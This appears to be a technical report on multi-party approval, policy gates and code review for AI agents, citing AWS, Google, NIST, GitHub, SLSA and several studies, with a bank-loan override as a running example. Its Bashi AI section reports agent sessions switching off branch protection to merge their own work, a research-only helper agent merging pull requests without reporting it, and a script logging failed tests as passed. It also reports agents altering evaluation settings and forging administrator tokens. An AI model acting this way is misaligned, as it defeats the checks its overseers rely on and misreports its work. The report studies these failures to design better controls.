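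Amazon's version is close to the sequence in the pseudocode. According to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, when a customer's employee tries to run a protected operation, it goes into a pending state. The approvers get an email and can see the requester, operation, account and comment. When enough of them have approved, the service runs the operation automatically. It uses the requester's permissions and checks them again at that point, so an approved operation still can't go through if the requester lost the relevant permission while the request was pending.

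According to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, a team needs at least three approvers, and at least two of them must agree. A request expires after 24 hours, and a missing response counts as a rejection.

Approvals in Google's equivalent, Privileged Access Manager, are broader. Google Cloud's *Approve or deny grants with Privileged Access Manager* describes how an employee requests a role for a limited time and may then use everything the role allows. In one example, an approver gives an employee the storage administrator role for 45 minutes, and the stated reason is to rename a file. The approver cannot limit the employee to that file, because the approval specifies only the role. In 45 minutes, a person might take a dozen actions, while an agent that performs one action per second could take 2,700.

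| | NIST's AC-3(2) | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals needed | Two | At least two, from a team of three or more | The organisation decides; one in Google's examples |
| What an approval permits | A privileged command or other listed action | One requested operation | Use of a role for a limited time |
| If nobody answers | Not specified | Rejection after 24 hours | Expiry after 24 hours, or at the scheduled start |

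A time-limited role is still useful for work like repairing a broken server, where the engineer doesn't know in advance which commands the repair will take and could hardly ask for approval of each one. The narrower approval is better for an override, because the bank knows exactly what it wants to do.

Google Cloud also lets customers appoint service accounts and AI agents as approvers. According to *Configure Privileged Access Manager settings*, this option is off by default, and someone with a separate settings role can turn it on. A software approver is a second party only if someone other than the requester controls it, which the setting does not guarantee.

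Because these services treat silence as refusal, they depend on approvers responding in time. Suppose a team has three approvers, needs two, and each has an 80% chance of responding in time. A good request then has an 89.6% chance of approval. If one approver leaves the company and nobody replaces them, the figure drops to 64%. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) announced a feature that lets administrators send test requests to find unresponsive approvers before an urgent request arrives.

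### What Jing measured

Jing's experiment is the most detailed test of such a system with an AI agent. Its four roles are the planner, policy gate, executor and auditor. The gate allows each action, refuses it or asks a person, and treats an unanswered question as a refusal. The executor checks the approval again before acting. The system has 1,635 lines of Python and 17 policy rules, and uses no language model to reach its verdicts.

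The test set has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks that the system should allow, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised dangerous operations, 31 cases that alter a request after approval or misuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults. Jing fixed the cases before running any version of the system, then tried them on eight versions with increasing protection. Five of these versions can be compared directly. Effective attack success is the share of disguised operations that a version permitted, excluding five operations that could never have run.

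| Version | Effective attack success | Altered or misused approvals blocked | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 98.3% | – | 0% |
| Gate that reads the text of commands | 43.6% | 2 of 27 | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 61.3% | 0% |
| The same, checking the exact bytes before execution | 30.8% | 90.3% | 0% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 90.3% | 11.1% |

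When the system checked the exact bytes, it blocked 28 of 31 altered or misused approvals, up from 19. The check had no effect on disguised operations, because nobody had altered those after approval.

The fall from 30.8% to 7.7% comes entirely from the sandbox, which the operating system uses to limit where the agent can write. Jing points out that this is awkward for the design, since anyone who quoted only the final figure would credit the four roles with a reduction that the operating system produced. The gate has to recognise a dangerous command, while the sandbox blocks a forbidden write whatever the command looks like. A bank could get a similar benefit by giving the executor's account no permission to edit the cut-off score, so that the executor could not change it even with an approval, however it was obtained.

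However, the protected system refused 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks. The gate refused none of them. The refusals occurred mainly because the sandbox blocked a temporary folder where the gate allowed work. Jing's simulation of the sandbox initially counted 11 refusals, but five of those tasks only read files, which the real sandbox permits.

#### Models told to ask for approval

Jing gave three models, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, only a prompt about seeking approval, without any of these software controls. Each model judged 150 of the cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations (349 of 447 readable decisions) and 94.7% of the disguised ones.

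Jing's headline figures count a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that an agent without a separate approver will grant its own request. A model that asked for approval of a dangerous operation, as the prompt required, therefore counts as having permitted it. The 78.1% figure is a fair measure of the danger when nobody else is there to answer, but it overstates how often the models ignored their instructions. GPT-6 Astra, for example, never refused anything but asked for confirmation in about a third of all its decisions.

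The models were inconsistent whether or not that assumption holds. With settings meant to minimise randomness, a model gave the same verdict in all five runs on only 49% to 71% of cases. The gate always gives the same verdict on the same action under the same policy. It also makes no paid model calls, while the models cost an average of $0.22 per decision.

#### Limits of the results

The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing reran 94 of the disguised operations against the real one. The sandbox's effect was measurable in 66 of these runs, and in five of them (7.6%) the operation took effect. The close match between the two rates is partly luck, because the five operations predicted to succeed in the simulation were not the five that did. Three of the five real successes deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, one was unclear, and one deleted a file that should have been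 out of reach. In 88 valid comparisons, switching off the real sandbox let through 45 operations that it had blocked, so its benefit is not an artefact of the simulation.

On a separate measure, which Jing calls "false allow", the deployed version permitted 23.0% of dangerous operations. As with the models, this measure counts asking a person about an operation as permitting it. A careful human approver would lower the figure, but Jing did not test human approvers. Jing also names an unmeasured risk, that an agent could persuade a person to grant it wider access.

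One researcher ran everything on one Windows computer with a fixed list of attacks. An attacker who studied this particular gate might do better. The comparison between the models and the full system is also rough, because the models judged only a sample of the cases. The gap is so large that this hardly affects the main conclusion, that a written instruction is no substitute for a check outside the model, but it matters more for anyone using 7.7% as a forecast for their own system.

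Jing found four programming errors, all by running the tests rather than by reading the design. One made the system refuse every request of certain kinds, so it looked safer even though part of it was broken. Another lost log records. A bank that builds an approval system should therefore try to cheat it on test accounts, including by reusing an old approval.

### Who may change the enforcement point

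Anyone who can edit the policy, the list of approvers, the signing key or the program that checks approvals can get any override through. All four need stronger protection than a single loan decision, and the agent or scoring system they constrain should be unable to write to them.

NIST calls the strict form of this mandatory access control, AC-3(3). It prevents users and programs from passing their privileges to others, changing the security labels on data, or changing the access rules. Discretionary access control, the looser and more familiar alternative, allows all of these. An agent that runs with its user's ordinary permissions is often under the looser kind of control, so if the user can edit the settings file that restricts the agent, the agent can too. A coding agent that can edit the rules requiring review of its own code is in the same position.

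Jing keeps the gate, the policy file and the log out of the agent's reach, and also stores hashes of the gate and the policy file there so that any later change to either is detectable. The need for this protection became clear by accident, when two test operations reached the live system and deleted a protected file during a first attempt to run the tests without the sandbox. An automatic check detected the loss, and Jing restored the file.

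Agents have also reached such settings outside research papers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents changed evaluation settings on the company's own research computers, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #195" (November 2026). Lee and Lee describe another incident that month, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents' test environment included a server that supplied them with software packages. They stole the key that this server used to sign its access tokens and used it to forge administrator tokens. An agent that stole the approval service's signing key in the loan example could likewise forge credentials that pass the signature check. The bank should keep the key in a separate device or service that signs approvals but never reveals the key.

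People still have to change policies, so changes to the enforcement point need separate approval. Being able to judge whether a loan deserves an override doesn't qualify Ben to approve an edit to the program that checks his approvals. For such changes, NIST has another form of dual authorization, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*. Two qualified people approve and implement the change, and both need the skill to tell whether it correctly implements what the organisation approved.

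The bank can reuse the sequence from the pseudocode. The record would contain the complete new policy file, the approvers would come from the risk department, and a separate program would install only the file whose hash they approved. The scoring system and the loan officers would have no part in the process.

AWS applies this idea to its approval teams, which it calls "self-protecting". An administrator can request a new approver or a lower threshold, but the change takes effect only if the existing team approves it. This stops an administrator from adding allies to outvote the existing members. However, if too many members leave, the rest can't reach the threshold to replace them.

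ContextNest's rule against publishing one's own work applies only in governed mode, which is off by default. Sulpovar and colleagues present the switch to governed mode as a one-line change to a configuration file. That makes the rule easy to adopt, but anyone who can edit that line can also turn the rule off. In a company that relies on the rule, the line deserves at least as much protection as any document.

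### Rules drafted by the agent they constrain

A system can block its agent from editing the policy file and still leave the agent operating under a policy it wrote. Suppose the bank asks the agent to draft an update to its lending rules because the agent has read all 300 pages of them. If a manager with the proper authority reads the draft, finds it reasonable and approves it, the software will correctly accept the change.

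Lee and Lee call this the authorship hazard. Their principle is that an agent should be subject to the rules but never their author, and by "author" they mean whoever makes a rule binding, not whoever writes the text. An agent may therefore draft a rule but not publish it. In their design, the agent has no route to the publishing system, which accepts only an approval tied to the hash of the exact draft. The agent can still influence the person who approves, and Lee and Lee don't claim otherwise.

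This can go wrong even if the agent has no goals of its own. In Lee and Lee's setting, an agent reads a company's database before it drafts rules for sharing the data. An outsider who can plant text in that database, even in a column name, may be able to plant an instruction in the draft.

Existing systems seldom enforce approval in software. Lee and Lee examined four that use language models to write policies or the definitions that policies rely on. All four papers evaluated the quality of the output, but none included a step for authorising its use. A fifth system, ActGov, asks administrators to confirm the policies that a model proposes, but its fully automatic version omits that step.

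#### Changes that leave the rule untouched

Lee and Lee made 90 separate edits to one data-sharing agreement to see what an approver might miss. A program compared the answers to 344,512 possible requests before and after each edit. Without any review, 75 of the 90 edits changed who could do what or weakened a duty.

Six of the edits moved a field from one sensitivity class to another without changing any rule. The agreement required the software to hide the names of companies, which belonged to the most sensitive class. Moving one of those fields, such as the name of the company receiving the goods, to the public class allowed 80 requests that had been forbidden. The wording of the duty to hide names stayed the same, but the duty now covered two fields instead of three. To a busy approver, such an edit looks like a label correction.

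The bank could have the same problem. Suppose its policy requires a second officer to approve every override based on "unverified documents", and the agent proposes to list creditors' letters as "verified". If the change is accepted, Ann no longer needs Ben's approval for overrides based on those letters, even though the rule about second officers hasn't changed. Under NIST's definition of mandatory access control, users and programs subject to the policy can't change either its labels or its rules.

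Lee and Lee also built an automatic filter that sends suspicious edits to two approvers. A filter that looked only at the policy text passed all six label changes, but adding a rule that every label change needs review caught them. The wording of the filter's other conditions also mattered a great deal. On a narrow reading, the filter passed 33 of the 69 harmful edits to the policy text. On a broad reading, it passed none, but flagged all 15 edits that had no effect, compared with two on the narrow reading.

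Lee and Lee constructed the edits to loosen the rules, so these figures show that the hazard is possible but not how common it is. The same author wrote the edits, the filter and the program that judged the results. Lee and Lee also counted an edit as caught once the filter sent it to a reviewer, so the study doesn't measure how often a human reviewer would reject it.

Approvers can probably protect themselves best by checking a change's effects as well as its text. Before the bank adopts a new rule or label, it can run last month's applications under both the old and new versions and list every decision that differs. If the list shows that 60 overrides would no longer have needed a second officer, a manager can notice the problem without having to spot the word "verified" on page 212. Someone other than the agent that drafted the change must provide the program that makes the list, and the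 program must load the labels together with the rules.

This kind of review requires human approvers. In Lee and Lee's simulations, a central office needed one approver for every 20 to 138 participating companies, depending on how many drafts each company submitted. They propose limiting how many flagged drafts an approver may handle in a given period and publishing the length of the queue. Everyone can then see a backlog, whereas if an approver clears it by signing drafts without reading them, the record still looks in order.

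## Code review when agents act through people's accounts

Software teams already routinely approve changes to a program before anyone uses them. If a bank keeps its credit-score cut-off in a settings file, lowering it from 660 to 640 means editing one line, and the bank approves the rule change when a colleague reviews that edit. Coding agents now write many such edits, and some also submit the approvals.

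Many teams do this work on GitHub, a website that stores code and its history. The official version of the code is usually a branch named `main`. A developer who wants to change it makes a separate branch, edits the code there, and saves each batch of changes as a commit. The developer then opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* describes as a proposal to merge one branch into another. Colleagues read and discuss the changed lines while automated tests run on the new code. If all goes well, someone merges the pull request into `main`.

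The author of a pull request is the requester, and the reviewer is the approver. The enforcement point is branch protection, a set of rules GitHub applies before accepting a change to a branch. For example, an administrator can require one approval and a particular test to pass. Without such rules, anyone with write permission can change `main` without another person's approval.

### Which approvals count

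Suppose Ann opens a pull request to lower the cut-off to 640, and the rules require one approval. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, she cannot approve it herself. Ben can, but his approval counts only if he has write permission.

After Ben approves, Ann could add a commit that lowers the cut-off to 600. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes two optional settings that address this. One dismisses an approval when later commits alter the proposed change, so Ben has to approve again. The other requires someone other than the person who pushed the latest commits to approve them. Under this second setting, Ben's approval also wouldn't be enough if he pushed the 600 to Ann's branch himself. The ban on self-approval misses that case because Ann is still the author of the pull request. GitHub considers dismissal the safer setting for teams worried about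 people slipping new content into approved work.

An administrator can also require approval from a code owner, someone listed in a special file as responsible for part of the code. The bank could make its risk department the owner of the file with the cut-off. Approval from any one owner is enough, according to GitHub's *About code owners*. GitHub reads the list from the branch that will receive the change, so Ann can't make herself an owner by editing the list in the same pull request.

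By default, administrators are exempt from all these rules, although a further setting removes the exemption.

GitHub's own AI assistant, Copilot, can write a change and open the pull request. Copilot is then the author, so the ban on self-approval would not stop Ann from approving work she had asked Copilot to do. Under the rule in GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, her approval does not count and another reviewer must approve the change. In effect, GitHub treats Ann and the agent she instructs as one party, which it can do because it records who asked Copilot for the change. If Ann runs another company's agent on her laptop under her own login, GitHub has a record only of Ann.

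### Copilot as an approver

Automated approval on GitHub is older than AI agents. GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts, could approve pull requests, so developers could write scripts to approve their own work. GitHub (2022) added a setting to prevent this, but let such approvals count by default to avoid disrupting existing projects.

GitHub chose the opposite default for Copilot. It announced two features in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (1 September 2026). Every Copilot review now includes an "approval assessment" of whether the change is ready, which never counts towards the required approvals. Copilot can also submit an approval that does count, but only if administrators turn this feature on. They can do so for a company, an organisation within it or a single repository (a project's store of code), and they can limit Copilot to certain files. New commits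 cancel Copilot's approval.

If a repository requires one approval and accepts Copilot's, a developer can write a change, get Copilot to approve it and merge it without involving anyone else. Copilot is at least recorded in the log as the approver, so an auditor can count these merges and ask who allowed Copilot's approval to count.

Ann can also influence Copilot's review in a way that she could not influence Ben's. Teams can store instructions for Copilot's reviews in the repository, and according to GitHub, Copilot reads them from the branch under review. Ann could therefore loosen the instructions in the same pull request that Copilot is reviewing. GitHub allows this so that developers can test new instructions, which is harmless while Copilot only comments. Once its approvals count, administrators have good reason to keep the instruction files off the list of files it may approve, along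 with the types of file it doesn't review at all, such as those that list the outside software a program depends on. GitHub advises teams to add a human review.

### A three-person company and its agents

The best evidence on agents that approve through people's accounts comes from Bashi AI, a London startup whose software reads borrowers' financial documents and drafts credit memos for investment funds. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agents' work for all 786 pull requests the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026.

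Manji is the company's technical lead and belongs to the three-person team the paper studies. Manji manages the other two members, both engineers, and also directed most of the agents, chose which incidents to describe and wrote the paper with an AI model's help. Nobody outside the company can check the private code or transcripts. The counts still deserve some trust, because they come mostly from GitHub's records and the main result is awkward for a company about to face an audit.

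The audit is for SOC 2, a standard that clients use to judge how a supplier protects their data. To meet it, a company should authorise, test and approve changes, but it doesn't need two people to do so. Bashi AI chose to show auditors that someone other than the author had approved each change.

Manji ran many parallel sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Some wrote code, one planned the work and merged it, and another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. They all used Manji's GitHub account, which had administrator rights. The engineers ran agents through their own accounts, and no agent had a separate account.

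Manji estimates that agents had a part in at least 657 of the 786 pull requests, or 84%. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. Manji inferred agent involvement in the other 428 because they came from the lead's account. The surviving transcripts begin on 14 September, so Manji could test this inference for the 342 merged from that date. An agent session had issued the command that opened the pull request in 330 of them.

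To find out who submitted the approvals, Manji searched the transcripts for approval and merge commands and matched each one to the GitHub event that followed. A hand check of 30 matches found one error. Between 28 September and 16 October, the lead's account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and an agent session submitted each approval.

Branch protection on `main` was on continuously from 3 October. Over the next two weeks, the team merged 263 pull requests into `main`, not counting those from a bot that updates outside software. All 263 had a valid approval from an account other than the author's.

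| Account that approved | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | The lead's | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
| Only the lead's, through an agent session | An engineer's, with agent markers | 57 |
| Only the lead's, through an agent session | An engineer's, without markers | 14 |

The last two rows together make up the 71 merges (27%) whose only approval came from an agent acting as Manji. In 57 of them, an agent also helped write the change, but GitHub's record shows one person checking another's work. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product.

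#### Unknown deciders

Manji made some decisions personally and had a session pass them on, and left others to sessions with orders to review the code critically. GitHub recorded both in the same way and Manji kept no separate list, so nobody can now tell how many of the 71 changes an agent decided alone. It could be none or all of them. The control was supposed to prove a second person's judgement, so this is a failure even if Manji read every line.

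At Bashi AI, an agent's decision may appear under a human's name, but logs can also attribute a human's decision to a bot. Chung and Hassan's *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026), a study of public repositories, examined 54 pull requests that the logs attributed to an automated approver. In 33 of them, a human had finished reviewing before a bot account carried out the merge.

The other 192 merges may not have had unaided human review either. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, so Manji asked the engineers five questions. One said they use agents to read the changes, run the tests and draft the review, then check the findings and decide what to post. They usually read much of a change but not every line. By this account, a person makes the decision behind these approvals, but someone who checks only what an agent found can miss whatever the agent missed.

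Both engineers thought review helped when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or extreme values. One of them found a test that had passed on GitHub "by luck" but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's computer.

### Checking a merge against the record

Manji wrote a short algorithm that decides from GitHub's records whether a merge had the evidence the company promised its auditor. Let *h* be the last commit in the pull request and *t* the time of the merge. The merge passes if both of these conditions hold:

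- **Approval:** before *t*, an account other than the author's approved exactly *h*, and that approval still stood.
- **Test:** of all the runs of the required test on *h* that started before *t*, the latest one succeeded and finished before *t*.

An approval no longer counts if GitHub has dismissed it or the same reviewer has since submitted a different verdict. By default, GitHub returns only the latest run of the test, which may have started after the merge, so the algorithm fetches every run.

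Events on 14 October include one case that passes and one that fails. Agents had built a redesign as a stack of eight pull requests, each based on the branch of the one below. Only the lowest, #1337, would merge into `main`. An engineer approved all eight between 17:05 and 17:15. A session then ran a single command that merged the upper seven downwards, one into the next, in 58 seconds. The highest, #1345, merged into the branch of #1344 at 17:16:47. This added a commit to #1344, so the engineer's approval now applied to an outdated version. The session merged #1344 nine seconds later.

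| | #1344, into a working branch | #1337, into `main` |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the exact version merged | None | 17:51:59 |
| Required test on that version | Started 17:27:29 | 18:06:05 to 18:06:30, passed |
| Merge | 17:16:56 | 18:06:44 |
| Result | Fails both conditions | Passes |

The test on #1344 eventually passed, but it started more than ten minutes after the merge, so it could not have justified the merge. Five others in the stack failed the check in the same way. Only #1345 passed the check, because nothing had merged into it.

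GitHub didn't block these merges because Bashi AI protected only `main` and the branch that feeds its live product. The merges broke no company rule, and the protection worked when the combined change reached `main`. GitHub dismissed the engineer's earlier approval of #1337, and the engineer approved the final version, which contained 1,325 changed lines in 56 files. Checking only the combined result is a reasonable design, but an agent planned and carried out the merges, and an auditor who reads the history will find seven merges made from the technical lead's account in under a minute, six of them with outdated approvals.

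Branch protection already enforces both conditions where it applies, so it may seem pointless to check them again. The second check is useful because it doesn't depend on the protection having been on. It gave these results for all merges except the update bot's:

| Period | Merges | Passed both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 103 (26%) |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 (69%) |
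| Enforced, from 3 October, all branches | 273 | 267 (98%) |
| Enforced, `main` only | 263 | 263 (100%) |

During setup, administrators could merge without approval, and they usually did. The tests had passed before 379 of the 391 merges. The six test failures after 3 October were the ones in the stack.

A merge can pass this check when it shouldn't. All 71 merges with unknown deciders passed because the algorithm compares accounts rather than deciders. It also accepts the latest run of a test even if earlier runs failed, so an agent can re-run an unreliable test until it passes.

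### How changes got past the rules

#### Switching protection off

Agents repeatedly turned off the rules that governed their own merges. On 25 September, one session extended branch protection to administrators. About an hour later, another session exempted administrators again, merged nine pull requests with its helpers, and then ended the exemption. On 29 September, a script reduced the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and reset the number ten seconds later. From 30 September, during urgent security work, a script exempted administrators before each merge and ended the exemption immediately afterwards.

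In the transition period, 17 changes entered the protected branches without prior approval. Thirteen were approved later, and four never were. Manji classes all 17 as violations under deliberate exceptions, and 16 of them fell under a recorded emergency change. The agents may therefore have been doing what Manji wanted. Still, agent sessions made every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts, and they could do so only because they had the lead's administrator rights.

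#### Failed tests recorded as passed

On 1 October, while the protection was off, the script that merged pull requests was the only remaining safeguard. After someone or something had re-run a failed test, the script read GitHub's combined status for the pull request instead of the result of the required test. It merged four pull requests and logged them as passing, although the required test had failed in three of them and had not started in the fourth. The script now reads the required test's result.

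#### Rules that existed only as text

In August, a session started a helper agent with instructions to do research and take no action. The helper merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. It did not report this, and the team found out through a routine query.

After mistakes like this, the team wrote corrections into files that later sessions were supposed to read. Of 45 such corrections from late September and early October, software fully enforced three and partly enforced seven. The other 35 existed only as text that a later session might never receive. An AI model helped sort the corrections, and no second person checked the sorting, so the exact split is uncertain.

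#### Conditional approvals

On 16 October, an engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub doesn't support conditional approvals, so it recorded two ordinary ones, and the lead's account merged both pull requests without the fix.

The engineer should have used GitHub's option to request changes, which blocks the merge until the same reviewer approves. But anyone with write permission, including an agent working through a colleague's account, can remove that block by dismissing the review, unless an administrator has restricted who can dismiss reviews.

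### Whether the proposed remedies would work

Manji proposes separate accounts for agents, approvals that only people can give, and protection settings that agents cannot change. The company had adopted none of these three days after the study ended, so they can only be judged by considering whether they would have prevented what went wrong.

Giving agents their own accounts would make the log clearer, but would not stop their approvals from counting. On GitHub, the permission to open pull requests includes permission to review them, so one agent's account could approve another's work.

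Separate accounts would also let people at Bashi AI approve code that they had directed agents to write. Manji's sessions opened 185 of the 263 pull requests through Manji's account, which made Manji the author, so an engineer had to approve them. If an agent's account had opened them, Manji could have approved all 185 alone. GitHub's rule prevents this for Copilot, its own agent. A company that uses a different agent would need an equivalent rule and a record of who instructed the agent for each pull request.

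Manji suggests reserving approvals for people by listing only people as code owners and requiring a code owner's approval. Agents could still comment, but their approvals would not be enough. GitHub takes a file's owners from the last line in the list that matches the file, so a later line that names no owner leaves the file without one. GitHub also skips any line with a syntax error. The list itself needs an owner, or an agent could propose a change to it that any reviewer could approve.

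On its own, this remedy would not have stopped the 71 merges, because the sessions were approving as Manji, who would be on the list of code owners. It works only if agents also lose access to people's logins, so the company needs both measures.

Agents could instead note in each review who made the decision. These notes would help with ordinary bookkeeping, but they are not independent evidence, because the agent is writing about itself. Manji therefore wants the person's decision to come through a channel the agent cannot use.

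Removing administrator rights from agents has the clearest benefit, because the sessions could not have switched off protection and GitHub would have blocked all 17 unapproved merges into the protected branches, including the four with bad test results. Security fixes would have been slower, since a person would have had to approve each one or suspend the rules. Agents would also have to lose the ability to report the results of required tests. Any account with write permission can report them, so an agent could simply report a pass. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, an administrator can prevent this by accepting results only from a chosen program.

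The stack needs a different remedy. Bashi AI could protect its working branches too, but each merge in the stack changed the next pull request, so the engineer would have had to reapprove six of them one at a time. That is a lot of work for code the engineer would review again before it reached `main`. If the company prefers to protect only the merge into `main`, it should tell the auditor and report results for each branch separately.

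### The two-person requirement in SLSA

SLSA, a set of security standards for producing software, has a stricter rule than GitHub's. Its "source track", added in version 1.2 (SLSA, 2025), covers the writing and review of code and has four levels. Level 1 requires version control, Level 2 a reliable history, Level 3 continuous enforcement of the organisation's own rules, and Level 4 two-party review.

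SLSA's *Source* says that, at Level 4, two "trusted persons" must agree to every change in a protected branch before it goes in. It defines a trusted person as a human authorised by the organisation. Either one trusted person uploads the change and another reviews it, or two review it. A change that Ann writes and Copilot approves can satisfy GitHub's rules but not Level 4, because Copilot is not a trusted person.

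The definition also prevents a loophole that separate accounts would create. If an agent uploads a change from its own account, the uploader is not a person, so two people must review the change. Manji could be one of them but could not approve it alone.

This would be a heavy burden for a small company. Agents opened or helped to write at least 242 of Bashi AI's 263 merges into `main`. Two human approvals for each would mean at least 484 approvals in two weeks, or about 160 for each member of the team. The company could halve that number by having a person upload each agent's work and take responsibility for it, since only one other person would then need to review it.

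SLSA allows exceptions for a "trusted robot", such as a bot that updates third-party software, provided that no one person can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent that takes its instructions from a single developer hardly fits that description, even if nobody can tamper with its code.

Two further conditions resemble Manji's check. Reviewers must approve the final version, and each approval applies only to a particular destination, such as one branch. The engineer's approvals within the stack would therefore not have covered the merge into `main`, so #1337 needed the fresh approval.

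SLSA treats lapses more strictly than Manji's check does. If anyone adds code to a branch while a rule is off, the organisation can no longer claim unbroken enforcement of that rule and has to start again from a later version. The ten-second lapse on 29 September would have been enough to break Bashi AI's claim. The company could claim continuous enforcement from 3 October at the earliest, but even then it could not show that it met the two-person rule, because SLSA requires two humans and for 71 merges the company can prove only that two accounts were involved.

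## Showing reviewers the override history without giving them approval power

Bashi AI cannot find out who decided the 71 merges because nobody wrote it down. A bank loses information about its overrides in the same way if it records only that Ben clicked Approve. A full override history would help Ben judge new requests, the auditor check his work, and managers decide whether the cut-off is right. But if Ben sees that the bank has approved forty similar requests, he may feel that somebody has already approved the forty-first.

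### What each record contains

For the loan of $12,000, the record might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original decision | Declined with 648 points, cut-off 660 |
| System version | Scoring model 3.2, lending policy 14 |
| Request | Ann asks for a loan of $12,000 on application 5127 |
| Reason | A former creditor caused the default on the credit report by mistake |
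| Evidence seen | The creditor's letter, with its hash; Ben opened it and phoned the creditor |
| Approver | Ben, who confirmed his identity with a code from his phone |
| Scope | This loan to this applicant |
| Expiry | 24 hours after approval |
| Outcome | Paid on 3 March; added a year later: all repayments on time |

The system version matters because the bank will replace its scoring model. If a later model can read creditors' letters, it will decline people for different reasons than version 3.2 did, so the old overrides will be weaker evidence about its mistakes.

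The evidence field should list the files Ben opened, which may be fewer than Ann attached. If she attached the letter and six bank statements and he opened only the letter, a later reader should not assume that the statements supported the loan. Software can log which files he opened, but not whether he read them.

Recording the scope and expiry of Ben's approval stops later readers from taking it more broadly than he meant. Without them, an entry such as "creditor's letter accepted" looks like a general policy.

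The bank should keep the same record of requests that Ben refused or nobody answered as it keeps of approved ones. Otherwise the history contains only approvals, and every precedent in it favours the applicant.

The log needs a few more fields when AI agents are involved. Jing cites compliance guidance that recommends recording the agent's identity, the person who authorised it, the data the agent used and their sensitivity, the operation, the result of the policy check, and a timestamp. The guidance also recommends writing the record when the event happens, whereas Manji had to reconstruct events from transcripts afterwards.

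### Append-only storage and hash chains

In append-only storage, programs can add entries but cannot change or delete them. If Ben finds that he gave the wrong reason, he adds a correction and both entries remain. The loan's outcome is also added as a new entry, since nobody knows it at the time of approval.

An administrator with direct access to the disk can often get around this restriction. A hash chain makes such tampering detectable by including in each entry the hash of the one before:

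*hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)*

Here *H* is the hash function, and *hₙ* is the hash of entry *n* together with the previous hash. The loan might produce these three entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann requests $12,000 on application 5127 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Ben approves the request | 7c1e | b920 |
| 3 | The lending system pays $12,000 | b920 | 4fd3 |

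Suppose someone later changes the first entry to $15,000. Its hash is no longer 7c1e, but the second entry still contains 7c1e, so a program that recomputes the chain will find the mismatch. The culprit can put the new hash into the second entry, but that changes the second entry's own hash and breaks the link to the third. Once the culprit has repaired every entry, the chain is consistent again, but its last hash is no longer 4fd3. The bank can detect this if someone beyond the culprit's reach, such as the auditor, has kept a copy of the original last hash.

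That copy also lets the auditor detect a simple deletion. If the culprit deletes the third entry, the first two still form a valid chain, but no entry matches the auditor's 4fd3. Entries made since the last copy aren't protected, so if the auditor takes a copy once a day, an administrator has up to a day to rewrite the newest entries.

A hash chain cannot make an entry true. If Ann attached a forged letter, the chain preserves the hash of the forgery.

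### Records that nobody wrote

A chain also can't reveal an event that no program recorded, because the recorded entries still link correctly without it.

A log can be missing records without any dishonesty. Jing's system wrote each decision and action to an append-only log, and in the main tests, which ran one case at a time, the complete versions of the system recorded everything. When several programs wrote to the log simultaneously, it lost 9.66% of records with two writers, 21.93% with four, and 31.32% with eight. Twelve lines were also damaged.

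Jing fixed this by adding a lock, which makes each program wait until the previous one has finished writing, and by forcing each record onto the disk before continuing. The log then lost nothing in tests with one, two, four and eight writers, repeated five times each, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. A bank that makes a few hundred overrides a day would hardly notice the delay, and would rarely have two programs writing at once anyway. The losses matter more for a team whose agents run many sessions in parallel, as Bashi AI's did. A hash chain needs a lock in any case, because two programs that read the same last hash would each add an entry linked to it.

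Jing found that programs reading the log silently skipped damaged lines, so nobody would have known the log was incomplete without a separate check that counts those lines.

To find missing records, the bank has to compare the history with data from a different program. If the table of loans contains 120 loans to people below the cut-off and the history contains 117 approvals, someone has to explain the other three. Refusals leave no loan to compare with, so the bank can number each request consecutively as soon as Ann files it. A missing record then leaves a gap in the numbers. This won't catch a request that Ben talked Ann out of filing.

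### Permission to read and permission to approve

Many more people can learn from the override history than are allowed to approve overrides. The software should therefore treat reading and approving as separate permissions, and let neither group edit the history.

Control AU-9 in NIST's catalogue of safeguards protects audit information from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. One of its optional enhancements limits selected privileged users to read-only access, so that an administrator who misuses an account can't also delete the evidence. Another requires two people to authorise moving or deleting the records.

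Commercial software makes similar distinctions. Veritas, whose products help firms review employees' messages, has a "passive reviewer" role for people who may look at items but not rule on them. ServiceNow, which companies use to manage internal requests, can show an approver the five latest decisions beside a pending request. GitHub displays Copilot's approval assessment but doesn't count it as an approval.

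At the bank, Ben needs permission to approve but not to write to the history, because the approval service adds the entry for him. Ann's access is harder to decide, because if she can read every past request in full, she or anyone who takes over her account can learn which phrases and kinds of letter have persuaded Ben. She probably needs only a summary of what the bank usually accepts. Past files also describe other applicants' debts and illnesses, so even Ben should see names only when he has a reason to open a file.

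A history that takes too long to load is unlikely to influence anyone. With 50,000 lines in the log, Jing's system originally took 164 milliseconds to find a recent record, because it read the whole log each time. Reading backwards from the end cut this to less than a millisecond. Finding the oldest record still took 228 milliseconds, down from 676.

### Why a past approval never satisfies the check

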